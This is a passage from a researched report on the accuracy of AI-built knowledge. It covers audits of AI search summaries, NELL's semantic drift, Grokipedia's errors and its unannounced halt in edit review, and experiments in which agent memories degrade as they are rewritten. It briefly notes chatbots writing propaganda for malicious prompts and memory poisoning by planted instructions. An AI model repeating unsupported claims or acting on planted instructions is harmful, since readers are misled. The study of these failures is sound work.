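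The rate could also be too low. Two people checked 100 of the model's decisions and disagreed with two, and in both the model had judged the claim better supported than it was. Only 40 of the 100 decisions were about claims the model had marked as supported, so the check could have missed a modest number of errors in that group.

According to NPR, Google responded that an overview sometimes draws on several pages and may involve additional searches. Drawing on several pages does not explain the result, because the researchers compared each claim with all the pages that the overview cited. Additional searches could explain it if Google used pages without listing them, but then readers could not check those claims either.

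Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sites an overview cited had little to do with whether it represented them faithfully, so better sources alone would not solve the problem. The cited sites were more credible than the first page of results as a whole, but not more credible than its top three links.

### Why the percentages differ

The published failure rates run from 5% to 90%, but they do not measure the same thing.

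| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | State-backed falsehoods, neutral and leading | Anything short of a full debunk | about 25% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Elections | A problem with accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | Trending searches | A claim that its cited pages omit, contradict or disagree about | 11% of claims |
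| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False news claims, including malicious prompts | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| European broadcasters, 2025 | News | Any significant issue | 45% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Kremlin-linked claims, neutral only | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda claims, including malicious prompts | Repeating the claim | about 33% |

The mix of questions alone can produce differences this large. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might repeat a falsehood in answer to 5% of neutral questions, 35% of leading ones and 60% of malicious prompts. It would score 5% in an audit with only neutral questions, 20% in one with equal numbers of neutral and leading questions, and 33% in one that used all three equally. Malicious prompts also test something other than knowledge, because a chatbot that can identify a claim as false may still write propaganda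 promoting it when a user asks.

Results also depend on the subject. In September 2025, the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 everyday questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. It rated Google's AI Overviews slightly above the Gemini chatbot on these questions, whereas AI summaries as a group did worse than chatbots on state-backed falsehoods.

The same answers can produce different results depending on the definitions used. Forum AI's 90% becomes 36% if only factual errors count, and the broadcasters' figure could be 81%, 45% or 20%. When NewsGuard tested chatbots on Russian disinformation in 2024, it counted both refusals and debunks as "No Misinformation", so a chatbot that refused every question would have had a perfect score.

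Results also depend on whether auditors count claims or whole answers. In AI Overviews, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. An overview makes about 13 claims on average. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one, so these claims tend to cluster.

Even when the same organisation repeats an audit, results from different dates are hard to compare. NewsGuard tests whatever claims are spreading at the time, so the rise from 18% to 35% in its audits reflects new questions as well as new chatbots. Sims reports that the share of answers with serious errors fell from 51% to 37% after the BBC's own test in February 2025. Companies can also change how their products handle the specific questions an auditor reports. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing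 AI summaries for them, so repeating the test would show fewer failures even if Bing handled new falsehoods no better.

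## The record of systems that build knowledge bases from the web

Audits record how a product answers on particular days. When a system adds facts to a knowledge base for months or years, researchers can also sample what it added in each period and see whether its precision is rising or falling. The longest documented case is the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which a team at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010 and ran around the clock for years.

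### How NELL worked

NELL began with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. The researchers supplied 10 to 15 examples of each. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the repeating loop that followed. Each pass took about a day. Programs called extractors searched web text and proposed candidate facts. An integrator promoted the best-supported candidates to "beliefs", the team's word for accepted records. The extractors then retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs before the next pass.

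The four extractors used different kinds of evidence. One learned phrases, such as "mayor of X" for cities, from 500 million web pages. Another looked for lists and tables that contained known examples and collected the other entries. A third used the form of a name, since a name ending in "peak" often refers to a mountain. The last inferred new facts from old ones, such as that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball.

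If *c* learned phrases led to the same candidate, the phrase extractor gave it a confidence of 1 − 0.5^*c*. This amounts to assuming that each phrase is wrong half the time, independently of the others. One phrase gave 50%, two gave 75%, three gave 87.5% and four gave about 94%. The integrator promoted a candidate if a single extractor was more than 90% confident, which for the phrase extractor took at least four phrases, or if several extractors proposed it with less confidence.

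The formula counts each phrase as separate evidence, even when the phrases all trace back to one source. If NELL had collected the opening dates of bridges, and the tourist office's page gave the wrong year, 1913, in four different wordings, NELL's confidence in that date could have reached 94%. The same could have happened if other sites had copied the date and reworded the sentence.

### Falling precision

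NELL promoted 242,453 beliefs in its first 67 days. Carlson and colleagues divided the run into three periods and had people check 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Cycles of the loop | New beliefs | Precision of new beliefs | False beliefs added | Share of all beliefs that were false by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 | 10% |
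| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 | 19% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 | 26% |

With 100 checks per period, each precision figure could be off by up to about 10 points, but chance cannot explain a fall from 90% to 57%. Overall precision was 74%. The judges also counted facts as correct if they had once been true, such as a former coach's team, so the share still true was probably below 74%.

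The errors were concentrated in certain categories. Of the seven categories the researchers checked separately, six had a precision of at least 80% in the last period. In the seventh, card games, all 25 sampled beliefs were false. Spam from online casinos had filled the category with strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". NELL added 2,472 supposed card games in that period, more than four times as many as in the period before. They made up 38% of the new beliefs in the seven categories and lowered the combined precision to about 58%.

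Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the overall decline. The easiest facts came first, so later ones needed better extractors to reach the same precision. NELL's mistakes also led it to make more mistakes. It is impossible to tell from a single run how much each effect contributed, but by the start of the last period, nearly a fifth of the beliefs the extractors were training on were false.

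### How one error led to the next

NELL correctly included "cookies" in its category for baked goods. Many web pages also use the word for the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, in sentences such as "cookies are enabled in your browser". NELL's phrase extractor therefore learned "X are enabled in" as a sign that X is a baked good. It then found "persistent cookies", which are computer files, in the same phrase. A second extractor, which classified names by their form, gave "persistent cookies" a high probability of being a baked good because the name ended in "cookies". With both extractors supporting this classification, NELL accepted persistent cookies as a baked good.

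The first belief was true, and the error could have occurred even if every page was accurate, because the system misinterpreted a word with two meanings. The phrase "X are enabled in" could then lead it to add other things that people switch on in a browser, such as pop-ups, and each of these could lead it to more misleading phrases. Researchers call this semantic drift, a known risk of bootstrapping, in which a program learns from a few examples, labels more data itself and then trains on its own labels.

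Carlson and colleagues had chosen different kinds of extractor to prevent such errors. If two extractors are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same candidate only 4% of the time. More than half of NELL's beliefs had support from more than one extractor. But the two extractors that agreed about persistent cookies had learned from the same entry for "cookies", so their agreement was a case of source dependence inside a single system.

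### Remedies

NELL checked new beliefs against two kinds of rule. The first made some categories mutually exclusive, so nothing could be both a beverage and a city. The second, type checking, required the parts of a relation to belong to the right categories, so only a zoo and a city could fill the relation "zoo in city". The 2010 version already had both kinds of rule, but its precision still fell. The rules could have stopped NELL from classing persistent cookies as baked goods only if it had already placed them in a category that excluded baked goods.

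The 2010 version also never demoted a belief after promoting it, so false beliefs stayed and continued to train the extractors. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of NELL that reassessed its beliefs in every cycle and could delete those that had lost support. The team had added extractors that used images and live web searches, and more than a million rules linked different beliefs and extractors. People had flagged 85,088 false beliefs during the first 802 cycles. Most of this feedback came from project members at first, and later from visitors to the project's website and its Twitter followers.

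By July 2017, NELL held about 117 million beliefs, too many for human correction to keep up with. Only 3.81 million of them, about 3%, were high-confidence. Mitchell and colleagues do not give a precision for the whole collection. They took 12 versions of NELL from different dates, had each one rank its 1,000 most confident new predictions for 31 categories and relations, and checked about 11,000 predictions by hand. Average precision, which is higher when correct predictions are near the top of the list, rose over the years.

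The rise does not contradict the decline in 2010. The earliest version in the later test came from cycle 166, long after the 66 cycles that Carlson and colleagues measured. The later test also scored a ranked list, not everything NELL had accepted. The team never ran a version without human feedback, so the rise does not show how well NELL would have done alone.

Results varied greatly by subject. Precision was well above 95% for rivers and body parts but well below 50% for capital cities. There are only about 200 national capitals, so a list of 1,000 predictions had to be mostly wrong unless it contained many variants of the same names. NELL could not detect when a category was complete, and it continued to search for planets after finding the real ones. It also classed phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions in sports teams, and could not easily detect the mistake.

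Mitchell and colleagues conclude from this that a system working alone can detect whether its beliefs are consistent but not whether they are correct. Under some conditions, though, the system can estimate accuracy from consistency. If two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and make errors independently, they agree with probability *a* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), which rearranges to 2*a* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1). Three classifiers give three such equations with three unknowns. If every pair agrees 68% of the time and all are better than chance, each must be right 80% of the time.

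But three classifiers that shared every mistake would always agree, and the same equations would put their accuracy at 100%. The Carnegie Mellon team therefore replaced the assumption of strict independence with a weaker one. On 15 of NELL's categories, the estimates differed from the true accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. As of the 2018 paper, NELL did not yet use the method.

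### Knowledge Vault

Google researchers described a much larger knowledge base, Knowledge Vault, in 2014. Most of the roughly 1.6 billion records that its extractors collected were wrong. But the extractors learned from Freebase, which people had helped to compile, so Knowledge Vault's own mistakes did not become training examples. The system also adjusted its confidence scores by comparing them with Freebase. It gave about 271 million records a probability of at least 90%, and a user who needed reliable facts could ignore the rest. However, this adjustment worked only for the kinds of fact that Freebase covered. Later work on Knowledge-Based Trust also distinguished false information on web pages from extraction errors.

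### An encyclopedia written by a language model

A language model can write whole articles, whereas NELL stored single records. The best-known example is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. The model Grok writes and edits the entries, which are labelled as fact-checked by Grok. Grokipedia had about 885,000 entries at launch and more than six million by August 2026.

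Much of the first version of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 99.8% of the entries within days of the launch and found that 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some entries without the notice were also copies, including one on an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's grammatical mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Yet only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites. A search agent that finds the same claim in both encyclopedias could easily mistake them for independent sources.

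The study also compared the sources that the two encyclopedias cite, using ratings by Wikipedia's editors.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Wikipedia's editors try to follow their own ratings, so this comparison favours Wikipedia. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for a branch of the foundation that runs Wikipedia. But separate scores based on expert ratings gave a similar result, with 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's going to higher-quality sites. The difference was largest in the Grokipedia entries without a Wikipedia notice, which Grok had apparently rewritten more. Of these, 11.7% cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia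 articles.

Studies disagree about whether Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) classified the citations in 1,000 matched pairs of heavily edited articles and found that academic sources made up a smaller share in Grokipedia. A second sample of 200 core subjects, collected in September 2026, gave the same result. Classifying citations suits the question better, because a count of the top 100 sites misses academic work spread over many smaller ones. However, both samples cover only prominent subjects, and the other six million or so entries may differ.

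Source ratings and political slant are different from accuracy. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), several language models judged the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles. Neither encyclopedia was consistently neutral, and even Grok rated its own encyclopedia less neutral than Wikipedia.

### Errors in Grokipedia's entries

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, checked up to ten claims from each entry on 1,000 of the subjects that Wikipedia's editors revise most often. They used a language model to compare the claims with Wikipedia and vetted websites. The evidence supported 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims, contradicted 1.8%, and was inconclusive for the rest. LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that the researchers had a model write from memory without searching, did slightly better, with 86.0% supported and 0.8% contradicted.

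This test favours both systems. Grokipedia copied much of its text from Wikipedia, and the model behind LLMpedia almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, so agreement with Wikipedia is weak evidence that a claim is true. The subjects are also among the best covered on the web. A person reviewed 99 of the checking model's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence. The model had counted 33 contradictions and the reviewer counted only 24, so the difference between 1.8% and 0.8% is uncertain.

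An entry on a less famous subject can be much less accurate. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word entry on his life. If the entry makes one checkable claim every 15 words, about 9% of its claims are wrong. Wikipedia's 700-word article on him has no errors. Adair classes only seven of the 32 errors as inventions, such as an award he never won (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026). He also credits Grokipedia with searching remote parts of the web and finding details that Wikipedia often lacks.

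A second entry merged the founder of PolitiFact with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. According to that entry, the founder managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970. As with NELL's error about cookies, accurate pages about two different things produced a false record because the two things shared a name.

Other errors came from pages that were already false. The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta found that her original Grokipedia entry accused her team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she calls this a hallucination but also traces it to a critic who had made the claim. By the definition used here, it is a failure of the page, which Grokipedia reproduced faithfully. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, found a false account of his conversion to Christianity in his entry. In *Grokipedia*, he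 gave the entry a C but considered that a good start for a first version.

People can detect errors in entries about themselves that a comparison with other websites would miss. But they are more likely to write about a bad entry than a good one, so their reports do not show how common such errors are.

### Corrections that stopped for five months

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly, but they can mark a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. In the first months, Grok decided on the median suggestion in about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits, more than half of them from Grok's own systems. Before it stopped reviewing edits, Grokipedia had approved or implemented 76.5% of the factual ones.

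The researchers found no further decisions on suggested edits after 24 April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including requests to add SpaceX's stock market listing of 12 June. To check whether Grokipedia was changing entries without logging it, the researchers compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text. During this period, Grokipedia, like the 2010 version of NELL, had no way to remove a false statement.

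Its record of past corrections was unreliable too. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the log listed many approved edits as rejected because the system could no longer find the marked passage. The entry on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week. Nine now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to contain the changes. An outsider using the log to measure how often Grok accepts corrections would get too low a figure.

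Updates resumed in late September. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* reports that Grok was rechecking the sources of many entries. It had checked Barack Obama's entry two days earlier but had not checked Honolulu's for about seven months. Grokipedia accepted a journalist's suggestion to add a video game's release date. Benji Taylor, the company's head of design, had said shortly before that Grokipedia was not forgotten, and a redesigned version 0.3 followed on 30 September. The company, now called SpaceXAI, did not immediately answer questions from ETV Bharat, according to the outlet's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026). In November, Adair still described the articles as too long and often out of date.

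### Grokipedia in other chatbots' answers

Errors in Grokipedia can reach people who never visit it. In March 2026, the marketing analytics firm Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia by AI systems, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia. In an earlier Ahrefs count, reported in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns*, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in 263,000 of its answers to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%, while Perplexity cited it only twice.

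Another firm, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia received 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations. Even if every answer in the Ahrefs sample had ten citations, Ahrefs's figure would still correspond to about 0.2% of citations. The two firms probably used very different prompts, and neither estimate can be taken to represent ordinary use.

A citation also does not show that the chatbot repeated an error, but the Guardian reported one case in which it did. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions and repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness. It cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, but not when asked about well-known falsehoods, such as those about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The Pravda citations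 also appeared where reliable coverage was scarce. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of sources and shows users which ones it used.

If other websites copy such answers, Grok may later find them when it rechecks an entry and treat them as confirmation. The citation counts show that the first step of this loop happens, but not how often an error returns to Grokipedia.

### What carries over from NELL to language models

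NELL's percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Its phrase extractor matched short strings of words, whereas a language model uses the whole passage and would rarely mistake a browser setting for food. But language models still confuse people who share a name, as Adair's entry shows. Saeed and Razniewski list identical names as a known weakness of their encyclopedia.

The speed of the feedback also differs. NELL retrained on its own beliefs every day, whereas a language model's errors can return to it only through text that it or its users publish, or through notes that it stores and rewrites. Stored notes are the most similar to NELL's feedback loop, because the system may use its own mistake as evidence the next day.

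*Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes wikis that a language model compiles from documents. Automatic checks flag claims that the cited source does not support and contradictions between pages. Like NELL's rules, these checks test consistency rather than correctness. They could catch a page that misquotes the tourist office, but they would pass two pages that accurately repeat its date of 1913, even if that date is wrong.

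Unlike model weights, NELL's records included the evidence for each belief. Grokipedia lists sources, but its merged biography of Adair shows that readers need to check whether each source is about the right person. Researchers could still repeat the 2010 test on Grokipedia by starting from the copy that Triedman and Mantzarlis published at launch, sampling the claims added in each later period, and checking them against evidence other than Wikipedia. The error counts published so far each come from a single date, so they cannot show whether Grokipedia is becoming more accurate as it grows.

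## Experiments on memories that agents write for themselves

Many AI agents keep notes and consult them later, so an old error can later be used as evidence, as happened in NELL. Researchers test such memories by letting agents write notes over many tasks or conversations, then checking the notes or measuring how well the agents perform with them.

### Four ways a note can be wrong

Suppose an agent reads about Harrowmere Bridge and keeps notes for a guidebook. It can make an error when it first writes a note, such as recording the year of a repair as the opening year. It can also distort a correct note through rewriting, shortening "closed to lorries in winter" to "closed to lorries" and then to "closed". A note can become outdated, as when the bridge reopens but the agent's notes still list it as closed for repairs. The agent can also accurately copy an error from a source, such as the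 1913 date on the tourist office's page.

Comparing a note with the pages the agent originally read can expose mistakes the agent made when writing or rewriting it. But finding an outdated note, or one copied from a false page, requires new information from outside the memory.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for safer memories called SSGM. It similarly separates invented facts, gradual distortion, outdated facts and "poisoning". The poisoning category covers malicious instructions, so a page that gives a wrong date by mistake does not quite fit it.

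### Measuring drift

Lam and colleagues measure drift with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Let *E* be the program that turns text into an embedding, *M* the memory after a number of updates, and *K* the true content. Drift is then

δ = 1 − sim(*E*(*M*), *E*(*K*)),

where sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. As an example of drift, the paper describes a user who likes mildly spicy food. Successive summaries turn this into a love of very spicy food, and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings.

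Lam and colleagues call this distance a "tractable proxy", but it is a weak measure of falsehood. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1913" differ only in the year, so their embeddings are probably very close. A correct note in different words could be farther from the truth by this measure. Nobody has a text of the whole truth to use as *K*, either. Lam and colleagues suggest using an unalterable log of what the agent observed, but that log may contain false pages.

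Tests on models' answers, rather than stored notes, confirm that similarity is a poor guide to truth. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared models' descriptions with correct reference texts. Average similarity was 0.88 when the model had recognised the subject and 0.80 when it had not, and the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), methods based on embedding similarity scored about 0.41 at detecting hallucinations, where guessing would score 0.5. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) offers an explanation: in one set of ChatGPT's errors, 87% were subtle rewordings or inferences that seemed to follow from the source.

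Lam and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on drift. If each rewrite adds at most ε, *T* rewrites add at most *T*ε. If the system restores its notes from the log every *N* rewrites, drift stays below about *N*ε, plus any error left after restoration. With ε at 0.001, drift could reach 0.5 after 500 rewrites, but restoring the notes every 20 rewrites would keep it near 0.02. The proof assumes that restoration works, and the paper has no experiments that test this.

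The limit also depends on what ε measures. If ε is the cosine distance between one version and the next, ten small steps in the same direction can produce a drift of about 100ε rather than 10ε, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle between embeddings.

### Memory that helps and then harms

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on consolidation. The notes were lessons about how to solve tasks, not facts about the world. The tasks included household chores and science experiments in text-based worlds, shopping on a simulated website, and grid puzzles based on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. To give the agents something useful to learn from, the researchers either used tasks that an agent had already solved or supplied correct solutions.

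Memory helped at first and then became less useful. On the science tasks, scores peaked after about 20 steps and declined through step 100 at every memory size, sometimes falling below the score without memory. On the shopping site, one method scored 0.64 with notes from 8 examples but 0.20 with notes from 128, the same as with no notes.

One experiment used 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The researchers gave it the same puzzles with their correct solutions and had it update its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). When it instead consolidated the whole set into notes in one pass, it still solved all 19, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes.

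The contrast was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass consolidation and 55.8% with updates after each puzzle. The original 100% may also have been partly luck. The researchers later used a set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. It averaged 58.5% on that set. If the set includes the original 19 puzzles and GPT-5.4 could solve those every time, the average should have been at least 79%. It is therefore unclear whether the 70.0% represents a loss.

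The larger set gives a fairer estimate of the damage from repeated updates. Accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. Even after one round, the notes had made GPT-5.4's results more consistent. It failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs but solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, so its average accuracy barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents were reading too much text. Padding the input from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, so length is unlikely to be the main cause. Seven published memory systems each declined from their peak in at least one setting.

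Newer models showed a similar pattern when they managed their own memories and could revise or delete any note.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models finished 10 to 22 points below their peak scores. Compared with their scores without memory, Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points higher, GLM 5.2 finished the same, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each finished 10 points lower. Some decline from a peak is expected, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. If each score comes from 50 puzzles, as in related tests in the paper, chance could easily change it by 7 points.

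### How consolidation goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues identified three mechanisms behind the faulty notes. In one, agents combined experiences that did not belong together. When a model had to consolidate after every eight examples, it often merged different types of grid puzzle into one lesson. When it was free to keep raw records, it eventually kept examples of all six types, but it needed 568 examples to do so.

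Agents also dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled them on tasks where they had to clean the object first. In a sequence of 15 science tasks, a memory carried over from task to task accumulated overgeneralised notes about five times as fast as one built afresh for each task, and useless notes about 20 times as fast. These rates are based on labels that a model assigned to the notes.

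When an agent saw only a narrow range of examples, its notes fitted those examples too closely. It could solve exact repeats of the puzzles but failed on simple variations.

Notes about web pages could go wrong in similar ways. An agent might treat two bridges that share a name as one, as Grokipedia did with two men called Bill Adair, or omit the words "in winter" when it summarizes a closure notice.

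To find out which part of an update causes the harm, the researchers restricted how GPT-5.4 could update its notes after each puzzle. Without memory, it scored 38.6%.

| What each update allowed | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewriting old notes | 43.2% |
| Adding notes, with old notes visible | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting notes, but not editing them | 64.0% |
| Adding notes, with old notes hidden | 70.0% |
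| No consolidation, only raw records with solutions | 76.6% |

The table only modestly supports the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Banning edits while leaving the old notes visible gained 6.8 points, about as much as the default method normally varies between runs. Hiding the old notes gained another 20 points, which suggests that earlier mistakes did much of their harm by influencing new notes.

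However, hiding the old notes is impractical. It did not help when GPT-5.4 updated its memory after every eight puzzles. The model also could not avoid writing duplicates without seeing its old notes, and the memory eventually outgrew the model's input limit.

Even with old notes hidden and no rewriting, accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with raw records. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to details the model lost when it first summarised each solution.

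### Raw records against consolidated notes

Raw records often worked better than the lessons that agents drew from them. On the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 52% of the time without memory and 91% when its input included the full raw records. It succeeded 57% to 75% of the time with three methods that consolidated the same experience.

Consolidated notes worked better than raw records in some cases. On tasks with simulated everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one consolidation method and at most 70% with raw records. On the grid puzzles, agents that could choose kept mostly raw records and consolidated sparingly. Removing those records and leaving only the lessons lowered accuracy to what it had been without memory.

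Raw records keep growing, so Zhang and colleagues still recommend consolidating them, but only when there is a reason to, rather than after every task. They also recommend keeping the original records as evidence.

For an agent that reads the web, the raw record would be a dated copy of each page. The copy would keep qualifications such as "in winter" that a short note might lose, but it would not correct false claims on the page.

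### Errors that return in new notes

Deleting a false note may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop in which a false rule influences an agent's actions, the agent stores a record of those actions, and a later summary of the record produces the same false rule. They call this loop "error reproduction". Deleting the original rule leaves the record in place, along with any other notes based on that rule.

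The direct evidence for this loop is weak. The researchers flagged a note as harmful if agents succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on tasks where they used it than on tasks where they did not. In most of the six settings, notes descended from a flagged note were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But a correct note could be flagged because agents may use it mainly on hard tasks, and its descendants could be flagged for the same reason. The paper also gives no group sizes for these comparisons.

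A more controlled experiment tested whether agents should store their conclusions at all. For each new task, the agents could write guidance based on raw records of earlier tasks. In one version they discarded the guidance afterwards, and in the other they stored it for reuse. Discarding it gave better results in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. The largest difference was for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where it succeeded 54.7% of the time when guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was stored. An agent without memory scored 29.3%, so storing the guidance cancelled out any benefit from experience.

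Across nine combinations of model and task, the agents that discarded their guidance succeeded 59.9% of the time on average, compared with 53.5% for agents with only raw records and 49.0% for agents with only stored conclusions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding guidance does not fully break the loop, because the raw records still contain actions that resulted from bad guidance.

False notes can also survive direct evidence against them. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent in a simulated house. The agent's memory placed it in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next memory update corrected the room but kept the error about the pot, which remained even after the agent repeatedly saw that the pot was empty. The location error later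 came back. The claim about the pot eventually became vague and disappeared, but the agent never recorded that the pot was empty.

The researchers selected this single case afterwards, so it does not show how often such errors persist. It illustrates that counting the false notes left in a memory can mislead, because an agent may forget a false claim without learning anything, and the same update could have dropped true claims too.

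### Notes that their sources do not support

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) used their method, DerivAudit, to check 400 unedited factual notes that AI systems had written from two collections of long conversations. They first checked whether the passages each note cited supported the whole note, then searched the earlier conversation for up to 12 more passages.

The cited passages did not sufficiently support 42.5% of the notes from one collection and 51.0% from the other. The wider search found support for about 60% of these notes, so many were sound but had incomplete citations. That left 17% to 21% of all notes without enough support. The search may have missed support for some of these, and an unsupported note can still be true. Two language models made most of the judgements, and human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of a sample.

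One note misrepresented its source conversation when it was first written, before any rewriting. In the conversation, a woman named Sharon Brown hoped to establish a sports academy, and a separate passage described her social network as supportive. According to the note, she was actively building the academy with that network's support. Nothing in the conversation shows that she had begun the project or that anyone was helping with it.

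Rewriting the notes then adds more errors. Liu and Zhao followed notes through repeated consolidation and counted changes in timing, such as moving an event to a different date, and in certainty, such as turning a possibility into a fact.

| Model writing the notes | Timing errors at first | Timing errors by round 4 | Certainty errors at first | Certainty errors by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
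| Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

These rates are far worse than the 2% chance of damage per rewrite used earlier as an illustration. For timing, Gemma's figures imply that at least a fifth of the remaining sound notes went wrong in each round. But the set of notes and the settings also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

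Errors like these can matter a great deal when an answer depends on the note. Liu and Zhao gave three models questions with the correct note, a distorted version of it, or no note. Compared with the correct note, the distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and having no note raised it by 93 to nearly 100 points. A strict policy that rejects many correct notes can therefore also do serious harm.

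### Checks at the time of writing

One defence is to have another model check each note before the system stores it. Liu and Zhao tested three models as checkers on 391 notes, 313 supported and 78 unsupported. Depending on the model and the instructions, the checkers accepted between 59% and just under 90% of the unsupported notes, and 84% to 97% of the supported ones.

Checking therefore improved the memory only slightly. If the system had stored everything, about 20% of its notes would have been unsupported. With the checkers, the share works out to 14% to 19%.

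Giving the checkers more of the conversation helped them recognise good notes with incomplete citations. Gemma admitted 95.5% of these notes, up from 58.0%. But the extra text also made Gemma and Llama more likely to admit unsupported notes. A note that combines facts falsely can look convincing when each fact appears in the conversation. In a separate controlled test, the checkers accepted 65% to 88% of invalid notes when the conversation contained plausible supporting facts, but at most 10% when the researchers replaced those facts with irrelevant passages.

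More detailed checking caused the opposite problem in two of the models, which stopped admitting most valid notes. When the checkers had to confirm four additional details, all of them true, Gemma's admission rate for the same valid notes fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's barely changed.

Wang and colleagues found that a stronger checker could improve one kind of memory. When GPT-5.5 screened lessons from the shopping tasks before storage, success rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the selected lessons to the system that normally discarded its guidance, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Screened lessons can therefore be less useful than guidance written for the current task.

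The SSGM design would also check new notes against a protected set of core facts and reject any that contradict them. This works only if the core facts are correct and remain so. If the 1913 date were among them, the system would reject a note giving the correct date, 1931. Lam and colleagues recognise a related problem, in which the system refuses a genuine change such as a user's new address.

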